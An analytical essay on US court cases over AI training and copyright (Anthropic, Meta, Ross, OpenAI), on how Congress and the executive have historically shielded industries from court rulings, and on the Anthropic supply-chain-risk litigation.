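Copyright owners have less to prove than a family suing over a chatbot, which has to show that the product harmed a particular person. Copying a protected work without permission is unlawful unless a defense applies, and an owner who registered the work in time can choose statutory damages, which Congress set per work, without proving any loss. Companies that train language models copy millions of works, so the resulting claims could bankrupt a developer. A ruling that training itself is unlawful would affect the whole industry at once.

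### Video recorders, file sharing and rented antennas

Courts have faced similar claims about earlier technologies. Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in the United States in 1975, and Universal and Disney sued the next year, arguing that Sony was responsible for the recordings its customers made. Sony won at trial in 1979 and lost on appeal in 1981. By the time the Supreme Court decided *Sony v. Universal* in January 1984, about one American home in ten had a video recorder.

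Sony won by five votes to four. Justice Stevens held that recording a program to watch later was fair use, and that a company isn't liable for its customers' infringement if its product is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", a rule he adapted from patent law. Justice Blackmun's papers show that he began drafting a majority opinion against Sony, but the Court reheard the case and he ended up in dissent.

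Napster, which let people copy songs from one another's computers, launched in 1999. Record companies sued within months, and in July 2000 a judge ordered Napster to stop sharing their music. By the time a federal appeals court upheld most of that order in February 2001, Napster had tens of millions of users. The company asked to pay a royalty instead, arguing that an injunction would harm the public. The judges refused, saying a royalty would give Napster an "easy out". Napster went offline in July 2001 and filed for bankruptcy the next year.

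Aereo, which started in New York in 2012, rented each customer a tiny antenna and sent broadcast television over the internet without paying the broadcasters. Lower courts declined to stop it. In June 2014, the Supreme Court ruled against it six to three. The Court reasoned that Aereo's service closely resembled cable television, and Congress had made cable companies pay. Aereo had fewer than 100,000 subscribers. It suspended service within days and was bankrupt by the end of the year.

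Legal doctrine explains better than entrenchment why Sony survived and the other two did not. The number of users can't explain it, since more people used Napster in 2001 than owned video recorders in 1984. Sony had no contact with its machines after selling them, whereas Napster ran the index that its users searched and could have blocked songs. People mostly kept their Betamax tapes at home, while Napster's users passed copies to strangers by the million.

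But few people depended on Napster, which was free, had almost no revenue, and offered music they could buy in any record store. Video recorders cost hundreds of dollars, and by 1984 manufacturers, retailers and rental shops all had money at stake. The rule that Sony won under was also new to copyright law. Five justices adopted it when the recorders were already in millions of homes, so the technology's entrenchment may have influenced them.

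Delay also affected these cases. Few people owned a Betamax when Universal sued, but the recorder became common during more than seven years of litigation. The record companies got their injunction against Napster in less than eight months.

The Aereo decision is a clearer sign of concern for an established industry. Cloud storage companies also send customers copies of files over the internet, and they feared that a broad ruling against Aereo would make them liable too. Justice Breyer wrote that the Court was not deciding about services that customers pay mainly to store their own content. The ruling therefore stopped a small company without disturbing a much larger industry, though a judge might do the same simply from a habit of deciding only the case at hand.

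### The four fair use factors

AI developers rely mainly on fair use. The Copyright Act tells judges to consider:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
- the nature of the copyrighted work;
- how much of the work the defendant copied;
- the effect of the use on the market for the work or on its value.

The second and third fair use factors seldom decide AI cases. Novels and news articles are creative enough that the second factor slightly favors their owners. On the third, developers copy whole works, but judges ask whether the amount copied was reasonable for the purpose, and training requires enormous quantities of text.

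The remaining fair use factors are purpose and market harm. A use is "transformative" when it serves a new purpose or gives the work a new character. Developers argue that training qualifies because a model learns patterns from books without offering the books to readers. Copyright owners have three theories of market harm. Under the substitution theory, a model reproduces enough of a work that people no longer need the original. Under the lost-license theory, the harm is the fee that the developer avoided paying for permission to train. Under the dilution theory, a model produces so many competing works that human authors sell less, even if it never copies a sentence.

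These theories differ greatly in how much they threaten the industry. Developers can often defend against the substitution theory by using filters that block copied text. The lost-license theory, if judges accept it, would weigh against fair use in nearly all cases of unlicensed training on commercial works. Developers call that theory circular because authors can charge for training only if the law already requires permission.

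### Bartz v. Anthropic

In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on a suit by three authors whose books Anthropic had copied. The company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites in 2021 and 2022. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". In 2024 Anthropic hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project and spent many millions of dollars on printed books, many of them used. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

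Alsup treated training, scanning and piracy as separate uses. He found that training was fair use and "exceedingly transformative", comparing the model to a reader who hopes to become a writer. The plaintiffs conceded that Claude had never given users infringing text, and he wrote that the case would have been different if it had. He rejected the dilution theory, reasoning that teaching schoolchildren to write well also produces competing books and that copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition. He found that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because each digital copy replaced a paper one.

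But he ruled against Anthropic on the pirated books, writing that there is "no carveout" from the Copyright Act for AI companies. Anthropic had built a permanent library of books it could have bought, and it kept even those it had decided never to train on. Each download displaced a sale, and buying the book later did not undo the infringement.

This result looks like the narrow ruling an AI company would hope for, since it allowed the training method and the company had already begun buying its books. But Alsup's reasoning doesn't depend on how disruptive a stricter ruling would have been. Anthropic had argued that licenses would cost more than they were worth, so it would stop dealing with copyright owners or stop developing the technology. Alsup assumed, as the authors claimed, that a licensing market could develop. He ruled for Anthropic anyway, because in his view copyright doesn't entitle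 authors to that market. He admired the technology, which he called among the most transformative "many of us will see in our lifetimes", so his own views may have mattered more than any fear of disruption.

His next decision greatly increased the damages Anthropic could face. The three authors had shown that the company pirated six of their books. A jury can award at most $150,000 per work, and only for willful infringement, so the company risked up to $900,000. In July 2025, Alsup certified a class action on behalf of the owners of books in two of the pirate collections. He left out the third collection, Books3, for which Anthropic had no separate catalog of titles and authors. After the lawyers removed duplicates and books without timely registration, about 482,000 works remained.

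Anthropic asked an appeals court to review the class certification and asked Alsup to pause the case. It argued that damages could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and that no company could risk a trial on those terms, however good its defense. Technology trade groups warned that such classes could ruin AI developers. Alsup refused to pause the case, reasoning that a very large loss would reflect very large wrongdoing. Anthropic agreed to settle later in August, before the appeals court acted and about three months before the trial.

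Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, slightly more than $3,000 per work, and to destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models. The settlement covered only past conduct and did not protect Anthropic against claims about Claude's outputs. The court approved the deal in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026).

| Award per work | When it applies | Total for 482,000 works |
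|---|---|---|
| $750 | Usual legal minimum | $362 million |
| $3,000 | Approximate settlement figure | $1.45 billion |
| $30,000 | Maximum if the infringement was not willful | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum if it was willful | $72.3 billion |

Anthropic announced in early September 2025 that it had raised $13 billion. An average award of about $27,000 per work would have used up all of it, and the jury could have set that amount without finding that the company acted willfully. The $1.5 billion settlement was more than a third of a year's revenue at Anthropic's mid-2025 rate, but about four weeks' revenue at the rate it had reached by March 2026. A fast-growing company therefore benefits greatly from settling late or paying in installments.

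The damages award against Joel Tenenbaum is weak evidence that courts treat small infringers more harshly than AI companies. A jury ordered Tenenbaum, a student who had shared 30 songs online, to pay $675,000, and an appeals court upheld the award in 2013. At that rate of $22,500 per work, Anthropic would have owed almost $11 billion. But Tenenbaum went to trial, and most people the record companies sued settled for a few thousand dollars each. Anthropic also settled, so its payment is better compared with those settlements, most of which came to far less per song than Anthropic paid per work.

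Alsup's conduct is hard to reconcile with the theory that courts avoid disruptive rulings. He certified a class that might have bankrupted a leading AI company, and he would not wait for a higher court. Because the case settled, no one will know whether he would have let a ruinous verdict stand, and no appeals court will review his finding that training was fair use.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's fair use order, Judge Vince Chhabria, also of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Thirteen authors had sued the company for downloading their books from pirate libraries and training its Llama models on them. Chhabria rejected as "ridiculous" the suggestion that rulings against AI companies would stop a groundbreaking technology. Meta had forecast revenue of $460 billion to $1.4 trillion from generative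 AI over ten years. If companies needed books as badly as they claimed, he wrote, they would find a way to pay for them.

He added that a company that loses a fair use defense often just has to buy a license, and must stop only if it can't or won't pay. If so, a ruling against training would be much less disruptive than Wilf-Townsend supposes, which weakens the case for avoidance.

Chhabria's own account of the facts shows why licensing may be harder than that. Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on licenses and negotiated with several publishers. It learned that individual authors usually held the rights for AI training and that no organization sold them collectively. When publishers did have the rights, they covered only certain regions. As a rough guide to the cost, the Anthropic settlement's rate of $3,000 per book would come to $21 billion for seven million books. That is less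 than 5 percent of the lowest of Meta's ten-year forecasts but about five times Anthropic's annual revenue rate in mid-2025. A license should cost less than a settlement for piracy, but requiring licenses could still leave the largest companies better off and threaten smaller ones.

Chhabria thought that training without permission would be illegal in most cases because it would dilute the market for the originals. Someone with an AI model can produce endless romance novels, magazine articles or biographies of Lyndon Johnson, and he expected sales of the human-written ones to fall. He called Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren inapt, since a child taught to write can't produce countless books at almost no cost.

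Meta won anyway, because the authors had barely mentioned dilution and offered no evidence that it had reduced their sales. They relied instead on the substitution and lost-license theories, which Chhabria called "clear losers". He rejected the first because Llama could reproduce only small snippets of their books, and the second because he agreed with Alsup that authors have no right to a market in training licenses. He stressed that his ruling bound only the thirteen plaintiffs and did not make Meta's training lawful in general.

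Mass Law Blog's *Kadrey v. Meta* points out that no earlier court had found against fair use because of competition from works that copied nothing. To prove market dilution, it argues, authors would have to show that a particular model produces full-length books in their genre, that readers choose those books over theirs, and that the model's advantage comes from their writing rather than from books in the public domain. Many technologies have made art easier to produce without making anyone liable. The US Copyright Office sided with authors on several points in a May 2025 report, which linked unlicensed training to lost licensing income. The government dismissed the head of the office the next day, without explanation.

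Kadrey was a win for Meta, but it is weak evidence that courts avoid disruptive rulings. The judge explained how future plaintiffs could beat AI companies, which a judge anxious to protect the industry would be unlikely to do. A stricter judge might have made Meta show at trial that its models did not dilute the market, because fair use is a defense that the defendant must prove. But Meta had data showing that Llama's release left the plaintiffs' sales unchanged.

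The authors are still suing Meta, claiming that it also passed pieces of their books to other people while downloading with BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. In March 2026, Chhabria let them add a claim that Meta contributed to those people's infringement, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria grants Kadrey's request to file 4th amended complaint* (2026). He refused to let them gather evidence for a class action until they survive summary judgment on the file-sharing claims. If they do, Meta could face a class action like the one that led Anthropic to settle.

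### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first federal appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training ruled against the developer. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in each judicial opinion. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a rival that answered questions in plain language. Thomson Reuters refused it a license, the law firm Stevens & Lee reports, so Ross got its training material from a contractor. The contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each pairing a question with passages from judicial opinions, labeled by how well they answered it. It used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions.

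The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared 2,830 headnotes with the memos and the original opinions. He concluded that no reasonable juror could doubt that the contractor had copied 2,243 of them. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld his ruling. *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) describes the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court found that the headnotes were creative enough to protect and that Ross had used them for nearly the same purpose as Westlaw. Ross ran advertisements comparing the two services, and some law firms switched. Ross's tool only returned passages from a bank of about ten million public judicial opinions and did not generate text.

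In a March 2026 letter to the court, Ross had argued that allowing fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security because the government "heavily relies on AI models", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026). The argument failed, but Ross had stopped operating years earlier and no one depended on it, so the ruling put no one out of work and took no service from anyone. The case is therefore almost no evidence of how judges treat entrenched defendants, though it is good evidence of how they read the law.

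*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* provides a small defendant to compare with the large ones. If courts avoid disruptive rulings, plaintiffs should do better against small companies, and Ross did lose on training where Anthropic and Meta won. But the comparison is poor. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, notes that Ross competed more directly with the plaintiff and that its AI was not generative. In 2025, before the appeal, Judge Alsup had relied on the second difference in declining to follow Judge Bibas's ruling against Ross. Ross's case also involved headnotes, which are less creative than novels, and that should have helped Ross.

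Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the court's treatment of merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect an expression when there are only a few ways to express the idea. The objection has some force because an editor has few ways to state a court's holding accurately and briefly. If courts protect such summaries, even a developer that copies only dry, factual text could owe damages. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the court's reasoning reaches well beyond legal research. Mills goes further, reporting that training can't be fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. The court's own summary of its holding is narrower, resting on a direct competitor's highly similar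 purpose. Lawyers expect to test the ruling's reach in pending cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

### The OpenAI litigation

The largest of those cases is in Manhattan. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025, a panel of judges combined a dozen similar cases before Judge Sidney Stein. OpenAI and Microsoft say that their models learn from books and articles without reproducing them, while the publishers say that the companies copied their work to build competing products (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). In September 2026, the parties asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial.

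Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works and want damages for each article. Damages would total $8.1 billion at the $750 minimum, $32.4 billion at Anthropic's settlement rate, and $1.6 trillion at the maximum. OpenAI could not pay the maximum, and Microsoft would struggle to.

Total damages depend on how a court counts the works. Under the Copyright Act, all the parts of a compilation count as one work for statutory damages. If each article counts separately, the publishers can claim 10.8 million awards. If each newspaper issue counts as one work and contains 200 articles on average, they can claim 54,000, and the minimum total falls to about $40 million. Appeals judges in New York have allowed one award for a whole music album, but separate awards for songs that the owner also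 sold individually. News sites publish articles one at a time, which helps the publishers. A judge who wanted to spare OpenAI could cut its potential damages 200-fold by counting issues instead of articles, and few people outside the case would notice.

On November 6, Stein approved 56 amicus briefs, which are filings from people and groups outside the case. The publishers' supporters include the record industry's main trade association, the actors' union, ProPublica and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. OpenAI's supporters include library associations, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the investment firm Khosla Ventures and the Justice Department. Harfield (2026), also writing for the Copyright Alliance, counted more than half of the first 52 briefs as supporting the copyright owners. OpenAI published excerpts from 20 briefs on its side, including one by the law professor Matthew Sag, whom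 Hendrix lists as supporting neither party.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, argues in its brief that training was probably fair use, but that ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers probably isn't. A ruling along these lines would let OpenAI keep its models but require it to change that feature or pay for it.

The precedents in New York differ from those in California. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the appeals court above Stein counted lost license fees as market harm because publishers already had a workable system for selling permission to photocopy articles. Alsup and Chhabria rejected that kind of harm for AI training. The Copyright Alliance argues in a brief that a market for training licenses now exists, citing OpenAI's deals with the Associated Press and the publisher Axel Springer, and Amazon's with the Times.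 But the same appeals court held in 2015 that Google could scan millions of library books to make them searchable, a decision that helps OpenAI.

Both sides had finished their written arguments on the authors' claims by November 24, and Stein had not yet scheduled a hearing, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026). He had not ruled on fair use.

### Which rulings would count as avoidance

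Stein has not ruled, so we can say in advance which results would suggest that he was lenient toward OpenAI because of its importance.

| Possible outcome | Would it count as avoidance? |
|---|---|
| Training is fair use because ChatGPT's answers do not replace the articles | No, if the same evidence would have cleared a small developer |
| The publishers prove serious market harm, but AI's economic or military importance outweighs it | Yes |
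| Training is fair use, but reproducing articles in answers is not | Only if Stein gives no good reason for setting aside the evidence of a licensing market |
| The question of market harm goes to a jury | No |
| Training infringes, and OpenAI must pay but may keep its models | Not by itself, since the license deals show that money can replace the loss |
| Training infringes, but each newspaper issue counts as one work | Possibly, given the New York precedents on works sold separately |

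A settlement would not show how Stein would have ruled. If he finds fair use, leaving out *Texaco* would be more suspicious than explaining why it does not apply, because the precedent binds him and both sides have argued about licensing.

The case against Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models that is far smaller than OpenAI, is a better test than Ross. Publishers including Condé Nast and The Atlantic sued Cohere in 2025, in the same courthouse as the OpenAI case and with similar claims about news articles. Cohere's AI generates text, as OpenAI's does, and the same appeals court would review both rulings. If Cohere lost on fair use and OpenAI won on much the same evidence, the law would be a poor explanation for the difference.

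## How governments protect industries from court rulings

If Judge Stein finds that OpenAI's training infringed copyrights, his ruling may not settle the matter. Congress can rewrite the copyright statute before or after he rules, and the Justice Department has already told him which result it wants. Industries have relied on both kinds of help for more than a century. Judges know such help may come, which could make them bolder or more cautious.

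### Laws that answered a ruling

Player pianos played music from rolls of punched paper. By 1902 Americans owned at least 70,000 of them, and manufacturers made more than a million rolls that year without paying composers. In *White-Smith v. Apollo* (1908), the Supreme Court held that a roll was not a "copy" of a song because nobody could read it as sheet music. The Court left the composers to take their complaint to Congress.

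About a year later, Congress gave composers control over mechanical copies of their music, but once a composer had allowed a first roll or record of a song, anyone could make another by paying two cents a copy. Lawmakers added this exception, called a compulsory license, because the Aeolian company had been signing exclusive deals with music publishers, and they feared that composers' new rights would otherwise create a monopoly. The industry now had to pay for copies that its court victory had let it make for free, but no composer could shut it down. The two-cent rate lasted until 1978, by which time inflation had wiped out more than four-fifths of its value.

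Congress moved even faster in the 1990s, when it responded to a ruling by a much lower court. Prodigy, an early online service, removed offensive messages from its discussion boards. In 1995 a New York trial judge held in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* that this made Prodigy a publisher, so it could owe damages for a user's post accusing a brokerage firm of fraud. A service that removed nothing would have been safer. Nine months later, Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Act, which protects online services from liability for what other people post and lets them moderate without losing that protection. Its two main sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that it does not cover text that an AI system writes.

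Congress rescued the Tellico Dam after *TVA v. Hill* (1978). The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency, had nearly finished the dam when scientists found that it would destroy the only known habitat of the snail darter, a three-inch fish. Congress had spent more than $100 million on the project, but the Supreme Court stopped it by six votes to three. Chief Justice Burger wrote that Congress had meant to protect endangered species "whatever the cost", so judges could not weigh the hardships as they usually would. Justice Powell predicted in dissent that Congress would change the law.

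Congress first created a committee that could grant exemptions. In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt the Tellico dam because it thought the dam was a poor investment even at that stage. That September Congress exempted the dam directly, in a few lines of a spending bill, and the agency closed the gates two months later.

### Laws that came before a ruling

Congress has also acted before any court could issue a disruptive ruling. In the 1950s it wanted private companies to build nuclear plants, but insurers would cover only $60 million per plant, and a government study estimated that a worst-case accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government money to the private insurance and capped everyone's combined liability at the total. A trial judge later struck down the cap, but the Supreme Court restored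 it in 1978. The cap is now about $16 billion, most of which reactor owners would pay themselves. In a serious accident, they also give up many of the usual legal defenses.

Congress protected vaccine makers after lawsuits had begun to drive them out of the market. Parents sued over injuries they blamed on the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and by the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 suits a year. Two of the three American manufacturers stopped making it. The third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. In 1986 Congress sent these claims to a program that pays without proof of fault, using a tax on each dose. The program has paid more than $5 billion. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court read the law to bar all suits claiming that a vaccine's design was defective.

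Gun makers gave up much less for their protection. From 1998 more than 30 cities and counties sued them, copying the strategy states had used against tobacco companies. Courts dismissed many of these suits, and none produced a ruinous judgment. Still, in 2005 Congress barred most suits over crimes committed with guns and ordered courts to dismiss pending ones. The law created no fund for people whose claims it blocked, though one of its exceptions let families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School win $73 million from the insurers of Remington, a bankrupt gun maker.

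The gun law shows that an industry doesn't need to be economically important to win immunity. Gun making is a small business, but it has millions of loyal customers and a powerful lobby. AI companies have money and customers, but judging by the polls, the public has much less sympathy for them than gun owners had for gun makers. The vaccine law may be a more likely model for them, because members of Congress could defend it as help for injured people. Passing it also took a vaccine shortage that parents and doctors could see.

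### How often Congress steps in

These famous cases could give a false impression of how readily Congress rescues anyone. Matthew Christiansen and William Eskridge (2014) looked for every federal statute from 1967 to 2011 that overrode a Supreme Court reading of a law, and found more than 250 overridden decisions. Overrides peaked in the 1990s and fell sharply after 1998. Most updated a policy rather than rebuking the Court, and the federal government was especially successful at getting the ones it wanted.

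Using a different count, Richard Hasen (2013) found an average of 12 overrides per two-year Congress from 1975 to 1990, 5.8 in the 1990s, and 2.8 from 2001 to 2012. The two studies differ on the 1990s, but both show the later decline. Hasen attributes it to polarization, which makes it harder for Congress to pass laws.

These counts leave out some of the protection that industries receive. A count of Supreme Court decisions would omit Section 230, which Congress passed in response to a state trial judge's ruling, as well as Price-Anderson and the gun law, which didn't override any particular ruling. But the counts also leave out failed attempts to protect industries. After Justice Souter called for national legislation on asbestos in 1999, senators drafted a $140 billion trust fund to replace the lawsuits. The bill failed in the Senate in 2006, and companies kept going bankrupt.

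### Whether a likely rescue makes judges bolder

In the override game, a court that expects Congress to act moves its ruling toward what Congress wants. This assumes the judge cares about where the law ends up. A judge who mainly fears economic damage might do the opposite, because Congress can repair the damage.

Suppose a judge thinks the law requires an order that would shut down a popular AI service. She values following the law at 40 points and expects a shutdown to do 100 points of harm. If she sees a 70 percent chance that Congress will act before the harm occurs, the expected harm is 30 points, so she issues the order. If the chance is 50 percent, the expected harm is 50 points, so she looks for a milder remedy. She can also make it more likely that Congress acts in time by suspending her order for a year, which is roughly how long Congress took to act after *White-Smith* and *TVA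 v. Hill*.

On this reasoning, judges should have become more cautious as Congress overrode fewer rulings. But the overall trend is a poor guide to how Congress would treat a particular industry. Congress would probably act quickly if an order threatened services that hundreds of millions of people use, but it might not notice an order against a start-up. A judge could therefore feel freer to rule against the most entrenched companies, the opposite of what Wilf-Townsend predicts.

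There are two reasons to doubt that judges often think this way. First, a rescue can leave the plaintiffs worse off than a modest ruling would have, as happened to people defamed online after *Stratton Oakmont*. A judge who sympathizes with the plaintiffs might therefore award only damages, to avoid provoking an immunity law. Second, judges also point to Congress when they rule mildly. The majorities in *White-Smith* and the Betamax case both said that new technology was a matter for lawmakers, and Burger used much the same argument in *TVA v. Hill* to justify a severe order. Deference to Congress in an AI opinion therefore won't show by itself whether the judge was avoiding a disruptive ruling.

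### The Justice Department's filing for OpenAI

Congress usually needs months to help an industry, but the executive branch can make its case to a judge within days. The Pentagon argued on AT&T's behalf in the 1980s, and the Justice Department asked for time to protect government BlackBerrys. On September 1, 2026, the Justice Department went further in the OpenAI cases and argued that one side should win the central legal question. It did so in a statement of interest, which a federal statute lets it file without the judge's permission. *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026) reports that the parties' motions were due three days later.

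The department argues that training is highly transformative, as Judges Alsup and Chhabria had both found. It says the judge should assess training separately from anything the finished model writes, since fair use depends on the specific use. It also calls the dilution theory, under which Judge Chhabria thought authors might win, "deeply flawed", because copyright protects a work from copying and not from competition. The novelist Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how he built sentences, and the department suggests that on Chhabria's logic she would have owed Hemingway money whenever she published a book.

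The department's first policy argument is about national security. It cites a warning from government auditors that failing to adopt AI could weaken defense, and argues that because foreign adversaries are pursuing the same technology, legal rules that slow American developers help those adversaries. It also argues that only the largest technology companies could afford to license everything they train on, so a ruling for the publishers would give those companies an oligopoly and subsidize "old mainstream media companies".

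The claimed threat to security depends on whether licensing is financially and practically feasible, but the department says in a footnote that it takes no position on that question. If developers can afford licenses, a ruling against them would slow them only a little. The oligopoly argument is also odd for these defendants, because Microsoft is one of the largest technology companies in the world and OpenAI already pays several publishers.

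Law professor Sag, who has argued for years that this kind of copying is fair use, welcomes the filing but thinks it separates training from output too strictly. He imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produces close imitations of them. He argues that it would be artificial to ignore those imitations when judging the copying that made them possible. He thinks judges should analyze training and output separately but consider what a developer does about outputs when ruling on training. That would matter in the OpenAI cases, where the Times alleges that the models memorized its articles.

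Sag also says he would be surprised if a court cited national security or competitiveness as its reason for reading the fair use statute a certain way, but not if those concerns influenced the court without being stated. It would be very hard to detect courts avoiding disruptive rulings for unstated reasons.

The weight the filing deserves depends partly on who supported it. According to Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*, it surprised the Patent and Trademark Office and the Copyright Office, and no career antitrust lawyers signed it, although they sign many such statements. In a footnote, the department dismissed the Copyright Office's report on AI training. Vivek Shah, whose publishing company Ziff Davis is suing OpenAI, called the government's argument muddled. In October 2025, an organization backed by major technology companies had urged the Justice Department to intervene in copyright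 cases against AI developers, as Schliep (2025) reported in *Tech-Backed Group Wants DOJ's Help In AI Copyright Cases*.

On September 29 the Third Circuit became the first court to rule on AI training after the government filed its statement, and it ruled for Thomson Reuters against the developer, the defunct legal research start-up Ross Intelligence. Ross had drawn the court's attention to the statement, and Thomson Reuters had replied that it did not support Ross's defense, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. Judge Montgomery-Reeves wrote that the case only appeared to concern the future of AI legal technology.

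That is only modest evidence that the filing lacks force, because the judges had heard argument in June and may have largely made up their minds before September. The department was also writing about large language models, while Ross had built a search tool.

### The record of the Solicitor General

Researchers have not measured how trial judges respond to statements of interest, but they have studied similar briefs in the Supreme Court. The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government there, often files briefs in cases between other parties. Studies by Jeffrey Segal and by Rebecca Salokar of the decades before 1990 found that the side the Solicitor General supported won 70 to 75 percent of the time.

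The Solicitor General's 72 percent success rate overstates the effect of the office's briefs. The side that asks the Supreme Court to hear a case usually wins anyway. In the cases Epstein, Landes and Posner studied, petitioners other than businesses won 63 percent of the time. If the Solicitor General mostly backed petitioners, 72 percent would be only 9 points higher than that. The office can also choose which cases to join, and a Solicitor General who joins only cases that look winnable will have a high success rate even if the briefs don't influence the justices.

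Ryan Black and Ryan Owens (2012) tried to remove these effects by comparing the office's lawyers with similar lawyers in similar cases, including lawyers who used to work in the office. The office's lawyers still did better, so at least some of the advantage seems real. Michael Bailey, Brian Kamoie and Forrest Maltzman (2005) found that justices were more receptive when the Solicitor General shared their ideology or argued against the administration's usual leanings. Patrick Wohlfarth (2009) found that the Court supported the office less as its briefs became more political.

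These findings suggest that the OpenAI filing should carry less weight than a typical government brief. The administration has promoted the AI industry since January 2025, so Judge Stein learned little from its support for an AI company. A filing in support of the publishers would have been much more surprising.

### When the government is the opponent

In the Anthropic cases, the government used its influence against an AI company. Defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In late 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses of the models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

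On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to concede. He threatened to declare it a supply-chain risk or to force it to supply Claude under a law for products essential to national defense. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it. The government then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, which sent the dispute to two courts. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on one designation. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against it on the other by two votes to one.

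| Question | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the department act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was there a real security risk? | No evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its models | Yes, since restrictions built into Claude had blocked government tasks |
| Was the process fair? | No, the company should have had notice first | Yes, it got prompt notice and a chance to respond |
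| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

The judges differed partly over how to interpret the same behavior. According to Lin, Claude had refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. She also noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and had kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic while portraying it as a saboteur. Judge Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, stressed a recent dispute over whether Claude's terms allowed its use in an overseas military operation. He reasoned that the dispute left the department unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

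In April, the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the designation during the case, in an order reprinted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but called it a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". They weighed this against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. They also noted that Anthropic's chief executive had said the vast majority of customers would be unaffected.

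The ruling is weak evidence about whether courts fear disrupting the AI industry, because neither outcome would have taken Claude away from ordinary users. It is better evidence that judges defer to agencies on security. The procurement statute gives the security judgment to the head of an agency, and judges seldom second-guess such judgments. Copyright law gives the Justice Department no comparable role in deciding fair use, so Judge Stein can disagree with the department without overriding a decision that Congress assigned to it. A federal judge in Mississippi has likewise let the pollution suit against xAI go forward, even though the department intervened on the company's side.

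Not all judges deferred. Judge Karen Henderson called the designation a "spectacular overreach" at oral argument, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), and dissented in September. Lin wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check". Party explains only part of the split. A Democratic president appointed Lin and Republican presidents appointed all three appeals judges, but Henderson still disagreed with her colleagues.

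On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment whenever they refuse the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Congress could also settle the issue. In July a version of its defense spending bill barred the government from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of Lin's hearing.

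### AI bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no general law that sets who pays when an AI system causes harm or that overrides state AI laws. Attempts to override state laws, known as preemption, have failed repeatedly. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican leaders were circulating similar language again by that November.

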